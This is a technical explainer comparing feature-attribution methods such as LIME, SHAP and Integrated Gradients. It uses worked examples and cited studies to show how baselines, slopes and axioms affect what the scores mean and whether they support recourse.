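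Han and colleagues tested explanation methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy in different countries. They changed the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved. A good ranking should produce a small movement. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the kind of change it uses to compute its scores, so testing with only one kind would have determined in advance which group came out ahead.

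Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nineteen counted a difference in sign as a disagreement. One described a refused loan for which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution to the refusal and another gave it a negative one. This participant thought that only the first explanation made the prediction trustworthy.

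Both explanations could have been correct. If the applicant had never been bankrupt, the slope would be positive, because a bankruptcy would make a refusal more likely. But the contribution relative to an average applicant would be negative, because a clean record makes a refusal less likely. It is unclear from the interview which methods were used, but a slope-based score and a baseline-based score would conflict in this way in a sensible model.

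Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. One of their models was a neural network that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, and so did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

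This split matches the last column of the table above, since one pair returns weights and the other returns weights times values. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods also disagree because complex models are harder to approximate, which leaves more room for false explanations. Their neural networks did show at least as much disagreement as logistic regression, a linear model followed by an S-shaped curve. But the split between the two pairs appeared in all the models they trained on the defendants' data, including logistic regression, where approximation is hardly a problem. Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on the same data and also concluded that most of the disagreement comes from how the methods measure an effect, and little from differences in quality.

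Results on other data fit less well. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the slope-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, resembled one another more than they resembled LIME or Kernel SHAP. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over single pixels, so the size of the features also affects agreement. The measure that Krishna and colleagues call sign agreement counts the features that are in both methods' top lists with the same sign, so it can be low simply because the lists contain different features.

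Researchers disagree about which group of methods to use. Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the model's weights when the model is linear, which for continuous data favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. Koenen and Wright reject these two as measures of a feature's effect on a prediction because they measure only sensitivity. The choice depends on whether the user wants the prediction's sensitivity to a feature or the feature's share of the prediction, but practitioners seldom chose on that basis. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements between methods showed either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to decide.

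### Checking a surrogate

The first check is how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and proposed showing users an estimate of the fit. This estimate would have been a useful warning for the cubic, because the line with a slope of +2 explains only 40% of the variance. One should measure the fit on samples not used to fit the surrogate, because a surrogate can fit a small number of samples well by chance. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME software that set samples aside in this way.

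A good surrogate also has to match the model at the input itself. In the linear example 10x₁ − 10x₂, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the surrogate's prediction at the input generally differed from the model's, and that more samples would not remove the error. The surrogate's features only record which bins the input is in, so its prediction cannot vary within a bin as the model's does.

Running LIME repeatedly on the same input shows how much the scores depend on the random samples. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. In their experiments, Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran the standard LIME software 100 times on the same input and reported the spread of each coefficient. If a coefficient changes sign between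 runs, its sign means nothing until more samples have narrowed the spread. Narrow neighbourhoods can need very many samples because few of the samples get much weight.

Scores that stay the same from run to run can still mislead. With enough samples from the cubic, every run at s = 1 returns a slope near +2, and every run at s = 0.3 returns one near −0.73. The user sees the change of sign only by trying a range of widths. If the sign stays the same from the narrowest width to the widest that matters in practice, the user can reasonably report it as the direction of the trend. If it changes, the user has to decide what size of change in the input they are asking about and choose the width to match. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths because all coefficients of the standard version shrink to zero at very small widths. Large widths avoid unstable scores, but they also make the explanation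 less faithful to the model's behaviour near the input.

With the standard software, a sweep over settings should include the number of bins, because when the model being explained is linear, changing the kernel width doesn't affect the coefficients, but going from four bins to five can reduce them to zero. A user interested in one specific change, such as two fewer missed payments, can check it most directly by making that change to the input and rerunning the model.

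## Blame relative to a baseline: a flat function and a minimum of two inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to divide a prediction among the features, and they treat blame as a comparison with the absence of the cause. Rerunning the model after a change shows the effect of that one change, but it doesn't produce such a division.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan first looked for an experiment that would show which attribution method was best, such as altering the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measuring how far the prediction fell. But the result could be due to unnatural test images, a faulty model or a bad attribution method, and they found no test that could separate these causes. They therefore wrote down properties, or *axioms*, that a fair division should have, and designed *Integrated Gradients* to satisfy them.

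### A slope of zero and a contribution of one

Their case against slopes rests on a network with a single unit,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise. Yet the slope at x = 2 is zero, and so is the slope times the input. This is *saturation*: the output has gone flat, so the slope is zero although the feature has had a large effect.

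Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance moved:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the contribution is 1.

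Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With a zero baseline and a single point at the input, the sum equals the gradient times the input, as *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) points out. Here that gives 0, while a single point at the baseline gives 2. Five points, the last of them at the input, give 0.8, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of the integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. Users can check the result by comparing the sum of the contributions with the difference between the predictions at the input and the baseline.

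Large networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) tracked an image classifier's output as the input changed from a black image to the full photograph. The score for the correct class rose early and then hardly changed. The Integrated Gradients attributions therefore came mostly from very dark versions of the photograph, which are unlike anything in the training data.

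A contribution of 1 correctly measures how much of the output is due to x, compared with x = 0, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change the output a little. From x = 2, no increase changes the output, and neither does any decrease smaller than 1. The average slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is ½, but the function doesn't have that slope at any point in between.

The sign of a score can also differ from the sign of the local slope. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions got positive scores and their interiors negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. No pixel can be darker than black, so each score has the same sign as the average slope along the path from black to the actual image. A negative score means that, as the whole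 image brightened along this path, the pixel's own brightening lowered the output on balance. Brightening the pixel slightly beyond its actual level could still raise the output.

### The Shapley value and the axioms

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For a model with n features it is

contribution of feature i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

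S runs over all sets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ outputs, about a million for 20 features, so most tools work from a sample.

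Integrated Gradients is closely related to the Shapley value. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) connect the two by cutting the change in each feature into many small steps and applying the Shapley value to the steps. Each random order of the steps traces a path from baseline to input. As the steps get smaller, these paths stay closer to the straight line, and for a smooth model the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

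Both methods satisfy the axioms in the table.

| Axiom | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction | The task is to divide that whole difference |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | Nothing else can account for the difference |
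| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero | It cannot have affected the output |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | A list of scores is a linear summary, so it should preserve any linear structure in the model |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | They play the same role |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs for every input get identical scores | Blame for an output shouldn't depend on internal wiring |

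Slopes fail the first two axioms, as the flat function shows. Some faster methods fail the last. Deep SHAP, an approximation for neural networks, computes Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Deep SHAP scores the inputs ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two and then the third, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies the last two first. For the whole function, each input's Shapley value is ⅓.

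Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions," but it constrains only their total. Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) corrects this, since a complete method could in principle assign the change in output to features that never changed. Integrated Gradients cannot do so because it multiplies an unchanged feature's score by a distance of zero.

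### One left shoe and three right shoes

Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). Say x₁ is the number of left shoes, x₂ the number of right shoes, and the output the number of complete pairs. With one left shoe and three right shoes there is one pair, and with no shoes there are none. Which shoes should get the credit for the pair?

Integrated Gradients adds left and right shoes gradually, in the ratio 1 to 3. Left shoes are scarcer throughout, so the slope is 1 for left shoes and 0 for right shoes. The contributions are therefore 1 and 0.

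To compute the Shapley value, we add all shoes of one kind and then all of the other. If the left shoe comes first, it makes no pair, so the right shoes get credit for the pair when they arrive. In the opposite order, the left shoe gets the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each kind gets ½.

Both answers are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced this example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of them. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the left shoes, which are the bottleneck. Its scores happen to match the slopes at the input, since another left shoe would make another pair and another right shoe would not. But it gives no credit to the right shoes, although the pair would disappear without them. The Shapley value reflects the dependence between the two kinds, but neither ½ is the effect of any obvious change. Removing either kind lowers the output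 by 1, so occlusion would give each a score of 1, for a total of 2 when there is only one pair.

The answer also depends on what "absent" means. For a similar case, the minimum of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, although their own formula gives ½ each. The printed numbers would be correct if the model left an absent number out of the minimum instead of setting it to zero. The 1 would then get a negative score because adding it lowers the minimum from 5 to 1.

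Further axioms can distinguish the two methods, but each is open to dispute. In the next table, the number of right shoes stays at three while the number of left shoes varies.

| Left shoes | Pairs | Integrated Gradients (left, right) | Shapley value (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 3 | 1½, 1½ |

With three right shoes, going from two left shoes to four adds a pair, yet under Integrated Gradients the contribution of the left shoes drops from 2 to 0, because right shoes now limit the number of pairs. (With exactly three of each, the straight-line path runs along the crease of the function, where the slopes don't exist, so the contributions are undefined.) The demand monotonicity axiom rules out this drop. It requires that if a model's output never decreases when a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower that feature's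 contribution. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with dummy, linearity, symmetry and indifference to the units of measurement.

Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality makes Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the resulting list. Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Few users would have a view on which split is fairer, and no experiment could determine which is.

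Researchers have often claimed more for the axioms than the axioms prove. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others had found counterexamples to the original proof that Integrated Gradients is unique, and they repair the proof with extra axioms. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) claim that only the Shapley value has these three properties: completeness, a score of zero for absent features, and a guarantee that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that adding the features in one fixed order also has all three properties. In the shoe example, always adding left shoes first gives them a score of 0 and right shoes a score of 1, the reverse of Integrated Gradients.

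### In what sense SHAP is linear

Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as a simple model of the original model. In SHAP and several other methods, including LIME, it has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where each z is a switch, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the prediction with every feature absent, and the other coefficients are the attribution scores. This is a linear model, but its inputs are the switches. For the shoes it is g = ½z₁ + ½z₂.

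| Present | Pairs according to the model | Pairs according to g |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Left shoe only | 0 | ½ |
| Right shoes only | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The linear model is exact when all inputs are present or all are absent, and wrong when only some are present. It can't represent the effect of adding a second left shoe, because no setting of the switches corresponds to one. For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the model is g = z. Its coefficient of 1 is the change in output when the input goes from 0 to 2, even though the slope at 2 is zero.

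The fit isn't local in LIME's sense, either. Lundberg and Lee show that one can compute Shapley values by weighted least squares, as LIME computes its coefficients, if a copy of the input with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, which forces the fit to be exact there. With ten features, a copy with one feature missing has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five missing has a weight 70 times smaller. But a copy with nine missing also has a weight of 0.1. Copies that keep almost nothing of the input count as much as copies that keep almost all of it, so g is a compromise between the neighbourhood of the input and that of the baseline.

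SHAP usually defines "absent" using a dataset instead of one baseline. The constant φ₀ is then the average prediction, and the method averages over possible values of the absent features. Researchers disagree about whether those values should respect correlations with the features that are present. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats the scores as explaining why the model gave this prediction instead of the average one. It adds that the average may not be the prediction for any input. If a classifier returns 0.01 for most people and 0.99 for the rest, the average might be 0.3, a prediction that nobody gets.

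### How far contributions can stray from slopes

The flat function and the shoes are extreme cases. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) derive a general relation between contributions and slopes for any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity.

Write the model as its tangent plane at the input plus a remainder R, which is the plane's error at each point. By linearity, the scores for the model are the scores for the plane plus the scores for R. The plane is a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each. For each of those functions, the dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, so completeness gives its own feature the whole difference. Every such method must therefore return

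contribution of feature i = slopeᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + score of feature i for R.

The first term is the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, and it is the same for all these methods. They can differ only in how they divide the linear approximation's error among the inputs.

The shoe example shows how this works, even though its function has a crease. At (1, 3) the slopes are 1 and 0, so the first term gives scores of 1 and 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because its line never crosses the crease, so the plane is exact along the whole line. The Shapley value also uses the point with one left shoe and no right shoes, which is on the other side of the crease. The plane predicts one pair there, but there are none, and this error changes the scores by −½ and +½. For the flat function, the first term is zero, so the contribution of 1 comes entirely from the remainder.

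For smooth models with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the scores for R, taken together as a vector, have a length of at most

L × d × M / 2.

Here d is the number of features, and M is the largest curvature over the input range, measured by the size of the Hessian. L is the most the method's scores can change when the model's outputs change by one unit. The bound is zero for a linear model but loose for others. For the Shapley value, L is at most 2√d, so with ten features the bound is about 32 × M. For a model that returns a probability, this bound rules out a discrepancy of 1 only if M is below about 0.03.

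Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the theorem's condition on L. A tiny, rapid ripple in a model barely changes its outputs but can change its slopes a great deal, and the scores with them. A direct calculation gives a simpler bound for this method, though. If D is the distance from baseline to input and M is the largest curvature on the line between them, the contributions differ from gradient times input by at most

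½ × M × D².

For the lender who subtracts the square of the number of missed payments, M and D are both 2 between one missed payment and three, so the bound is 4. The contribution is −8 and the slope times the distance is −12, so the difference equals the bound. Halving the distance to the baseline halves the slope term but cuts the bound to a quarter. Contributions can therefore be read as slopes times distances when the baseline is close enough, but they then account for only a small difference in the prediction.

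Neither bound is much use for networks with creases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to such networks by smoothing the creases, but finer smoothing increases the curvature where each crease was, so M grows without limit. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that, without some limit on how the model bends, complete and linear scores cannot in general reveal its behaviour near the input.

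### The search for a neutral baseline

Changing only the baseline also changes the contributions. Throughout this table, the input is one left shoe and three right shoes, and the slopes are 1 and 0.

| Baseline (left, right) | Change in pairs | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +1 | +1, 0 | +½, +½ |
| 1, 0 | +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 4, 4 | −3 | −3, 0 | −2½, −½ |

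The methods agree with each other in the second and third rows, but each gives a different answer there than in the first row, so the baseline matters more here than the choice of method.

Sundararajan and colleagues think that most networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. They recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, but they also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal. A score near zero doesn't guarantee this, because an imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline, the explanation would contain traces of the microscope.

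It is hard to find a baseline value that represents missing information. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets a contribution of zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. A baseline of any other single colour gives no credit to parts of the image in that colour. In a hypothetical medical model with a blood sugar baseline of zero, a patient's blood sugar level of zero would contribute nothing to the prediction, although that level would be fatal. The problem is worse for features that record categories. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that if a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four categories, zero is one of the categories and does not mean that the information is missing.

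Using an average as the baseline avoids some of these problems but creates others. Higgs and colleagues warn that the average state of a physical system may never occur, in which case the model has not been trained on anything like it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) calls the need for a baseline a possible fundamental flaw of Integrated Gradients. The baseline has to suit every input and stay close to the data, and such a point may not exist. This argument seems right for blood sugar. A doctor can learn something from any level, so no level can represent a lack of information.

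Experiments haven't found a best baseline either. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training photographs or from uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred copy of the photograph did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on whether the test and the baseline represent missing pixels in the same way. Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods. Uniform noise often did little better than a random control, if at all, while averages of the training data generally did well.

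One response is to use many baselines and average the scores. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such methods, which depend less on any single baseline. But the user then has to choose a distribution of baselines, as Sturmfels and colleagues concede. Averaging can also hide differences between baselines. With Integrated Gradients, the left shoe contributes +1 against the first baseline in the table and −1 against the third, and the average of zero suggests that the shoe doesn't matter. Merrick and Taly note in *The Explanation Game* (2019) that a feature's scores can have opposite signs for different baselines. They recommend choosing baselines to fit a specific question and looking at the whole spread of scores.

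Other researchers define a neutral baseline by the model's output. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo and colleagues, 2020) proposes a baseline whose prediction equals the decision-maker's threshold. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) holds that a baseline lies on the decision boundary by definition, since the model's output favors neither class there. With such a baseline, the total measures how far the input is from the other decision. The shares still depend on which boundary point is used, since the refused loan applicant's two baselines gave different shares even though both scored exactly 60. Morasso and colleagues therefore choose one boundary point for each input by a fixed criterion, which they tested on synthetic data.

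They also want the sign to show which way an increase in the feature would push the prediction. In their example, if a larger hippocampus (a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease) moves a patient towards the "healthy" class, the score should be positive. A boundary baseline can't guarantee this. A patient whose hippocampus is smaller than the baseline's gets a negative contribution to "healthy", even though an increase would move the prediction towards that class.

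*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes that the baseline for medical data be a counterfactual version of the same patient, changed just enough to make the prediction neutral. It proves that, in the ideal case, all the credit goes to the features that differ between the patient and the counterfactual. Unchanged features get none because their distance from the baseline is zero, so the choice of counterfactual determines which features can get any blame.

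Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own values for anything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on. Age then gets a contribution of zero, even if the model penalises it heavily.

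## A test on eight datasets: does the sign say which way to move?

Someone who wants a better decision from a model needs to know which features to raise and which to lower. A contribution can point the wrong way even when the model has only one feature. Take

f(x) = x(2 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. At x = 1.5 the output is 0.75. With a baseline of 0, completeness gives the only feature the whole difference, so its contribution is +0.75. The slope at 1.5 is −1. The feature gets positive credit for the output, yet raising it would lower the output.

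People use contributions to predict the effects of changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The paper examines two such tasks. One is *recourse*, finding a change to the input that leads to a better decision. The other is checking whether the output depends on a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

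### The theorem

Consider one feature, and an interval that extends a distance δ on either side of its value at the input. Suppose the model behaves in one of two ways within that interval, g₀ or g₁. For recourse, g₀ might be rising and g₁ falling. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which it is. Any rule for deciding, including one that involves coin flips, turns the list of scores into a probability of choosing g₁. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

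specificity = the lowest probability of choosing g₀ among all models that behave like g₀,

sensitivity = the lowest probability of choosing g₁ among all models that behave like g₁.

A user who ignores the scores and chooses g₁ with probability r has a specificity of 1 − r and a sensitivity of r, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule based on its scores,

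specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

So no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. "Linear" here means only that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the interval, and that the set of possible models includes functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the interval and straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

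The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value. The table applies this to an input of 1.5 and a baseline of 0. Each model is a straight line between 1.3 and 1.7, and another straight line connects that segment to the model's value at the baseline.

| Slope between 1.3 and 1.7 | Output at the input | Output at the baseline | Contribution |
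|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The first two models have the same score and opposite slopes, so any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. If it chooses "falling" with probability r, it is right about the falling model with probability r and about the rising one with probability 1 − r. The flat model also has the same score, so the score doesn't show whether the output depends on the feature. Adding features doesn't help, because the models can ignore the new features, which then get scores of zero. If the baseline is a whole dataset, one can tilt the outer line until the average output has the required value.

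Different models can share a score because a few numbers can't describe a whole function. The theorem makes the stronger claim that, at any input, these models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. Making the interval smaller doesn't help, since the contribution still depends on the output at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with the slope, which they prove does show whether the output reacts to a sufficiently small change. But in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model. No single size would work for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at the input and steep right beside it.

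### How often the sign is wrong

One could object that specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, and that the models in the proof may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests also have to work for every possibility that the hypothesis allows. They also give a result about averages, for the models

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x,

where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1, where the slope is n·a − 1. The contribution is

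a(1 − m) − (1 − b),

where m is the average of xⁿ over the baseline and b is the average of x. They state that if m lies between ½ and 1, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time. For n = 2 and b = 0, the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the contribution is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m), which is more than 2. A standard normal number falls between 0.5 and 2 about 29% of the time.

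The proof sets b to zero without listing this as a condition, and the result can fail when b is not zero. A single baseline at x = 0.8 gives m = 0.64 for n = 2, which the stated condition allows. The contribution is then positive when a is above 0.56, so the signs differ only when a lies between 0.50 and 0.56, about 2% of the time. Because this baseline is close to the input, the contribution is nearly the slope times the distance between them. The range from a quarter to a half therefore applies to baselines centred on zero, and the sign can be much more reliable with other baselines.

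### The eight datasets

Trained networks might also behave better than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on real data. Five datasets were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothes, and animals and vehicles. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset from different random seeds and explained predictions for 20 test examples. The networks were reasonably accurate, averaging 80% to 100% on the seven classification datasets.

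To find the correct answer for a feature, they made 20 copies of the example and varied only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten. The first task was to decide whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The rule was to answer "raise" if the score was above a threshold. The second task was to decide whether the output depended on the feature. It counted as dependent if it varied more across the copies than in 80% of a comparison set built from 100 other examples. For this task, the rule compared the absolute value of the score with a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a poor result.

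SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all of the tests. On the tabular data, slopes, SmoothGrad and the continuous version of LIME did much better than chance in some tests but no better than chance in many others. On the images, every method was close to chance.

Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's lowest value as the baseline than with its average. This is expected because the lowest values, like the black baseline for retinal photographs, give each contribution the sign of the average slope along the path. With the average as the baseline, features with below-average values get the opposite sign.

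The same flipping would put Integrated Gradients near chance on the first task even if the network were perfectly linear. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that all the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, but for contributions this requires dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline, which their rule did not do. The poor results on the first task therefore show that a user who reads the raw sign as a direction will often go wrong, but not that trained networks are as irregular as the models in the proof. On the second task the rule ignored signs, so the flipping can't explain the poor results there.

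The failure of slopes on images is also puzzling. A slope gives the correct direction for any small enough change, yet Bilodeau and colleagues report similar results when they varied features by as little as 1% of their range. They conjecture that slopes did better on tabular data because the networks were simpler. Rounding could also have contributed. With even smaller changes, the computed output often stayed the same, and their scoring counts a tie as a reason to lower the feature. A single pixel may have too little effect on a confident image classifier for this kind of test.

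### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For one feature, this takes little computation. With f(x) = x(2 − x), the output is 0.75 at 1.5, 0.84 at 1.4 and 0.64 at 1.6, so a small decrease from 1.5 raises the output and a small increase lowers it. The amount of computation becomes a problem when many features can change together and the user wants a guarantee.

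Suppose the output is zero or less throughout some range if the model ignores the features, and reaches at least ε somewhere in that range if it doesn't. Each of the p features can move by up to δ, and the output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any feature. The user runs the model at n random points in the range and concludes that the features matter if any output is above zero. This never gives a false alarm. If the output does reach ε, it stays positive up to a distance of ε/L from the peak, so Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting it as

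1 − [1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ]ⁿ.

Their example has ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%. Each random point has a chance of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, of landing near the peak. They report detecting the dependence more than 90% of the time with roughly 20,000 evaluations, but their formula gives about 22,000. The same detection rate would take five evaluations with one feature and about 210 million with twenty.

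The formula also assumes that the peak isn't at the edge of the range. If the peak is in a corner, only half of the interval around it lies inside the range for each feature, so the chance per point falls to 0.2¹⁰ and the ten-feature example needs about 22 million evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, whatever points the user chooses. Users with a narrower question, such as the effect of erasing the watermark, need only one evaluation.

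Slopes can reduce the amount of searching. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) studies a rule that moves a rejected input in the direction in which its score rises fastest, and stops where the tangent plane reaches the acceptance threshold. Suppose the threshold for x(2 − x) is 0.9 and the input is again 1.5. The output is 0.15 too low and the slope is −1, so the rule lowers x by 0.15, to 1.35. The output there is 0.8775, still a little too low. The slope gave the right direction, but the step was too short because the model curves downwards.

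Yueksel shows that, for short steps, the rule succeeds if the score curves upwards along the path and fails if it curves downwards. Across 80 small models, the share of rejected people for whom the step succeeded had a correlation of 0.985 with the share whose score curved upwards. Evaluating the score once more, at the end of the step, can correct much of the error. In the example, the score at that point falls short by 0.0225, which implies a second derivative of −2. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the correct decrease of 0.184.

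Yueksel also found that the success of the uncorrected step depends heavily on how the model's score is scaled. On three datasets about criminal defendants, credit and income, rescaling the score without changing any decision could move the success rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. Such rescaling changes the length of the step but not its direction. Yueksel prefers evaluating the model at many points along the path when that is feasible.

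### Recourse without sudden jumps

Similar people should presumably get similar advice, so a method's scores should change gradually as the input changes. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models, no method that provides recourse can meet this requirement. They say that a method provides recourse if its list of scores, read as a direction, points to a change that the user can make and that improves the output enough, whenever such a change exists.

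The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a user can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. If x is above 0.25, only moving right works, so the score must be positive, and if x is below −0.25, only moving left works, so the score must be negative. Between these values, either direction works. A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in that range, and there it gives the user no direction even though both would succeed.

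SmoothGrad has this problem. Its score for x² is 2x at any noise level, which is zero at x = 0. Integrated Gradients can fail over a much larger region. For f(x) = exp(−x²) and a baseline of 0, its score is f(x) − 1, or about −0.63 at both x = 1 and x = −1. A user who wants to lower the output by a small step has to move right from 1 and left from −1, so no fixed rule for reading the sign works at both points.

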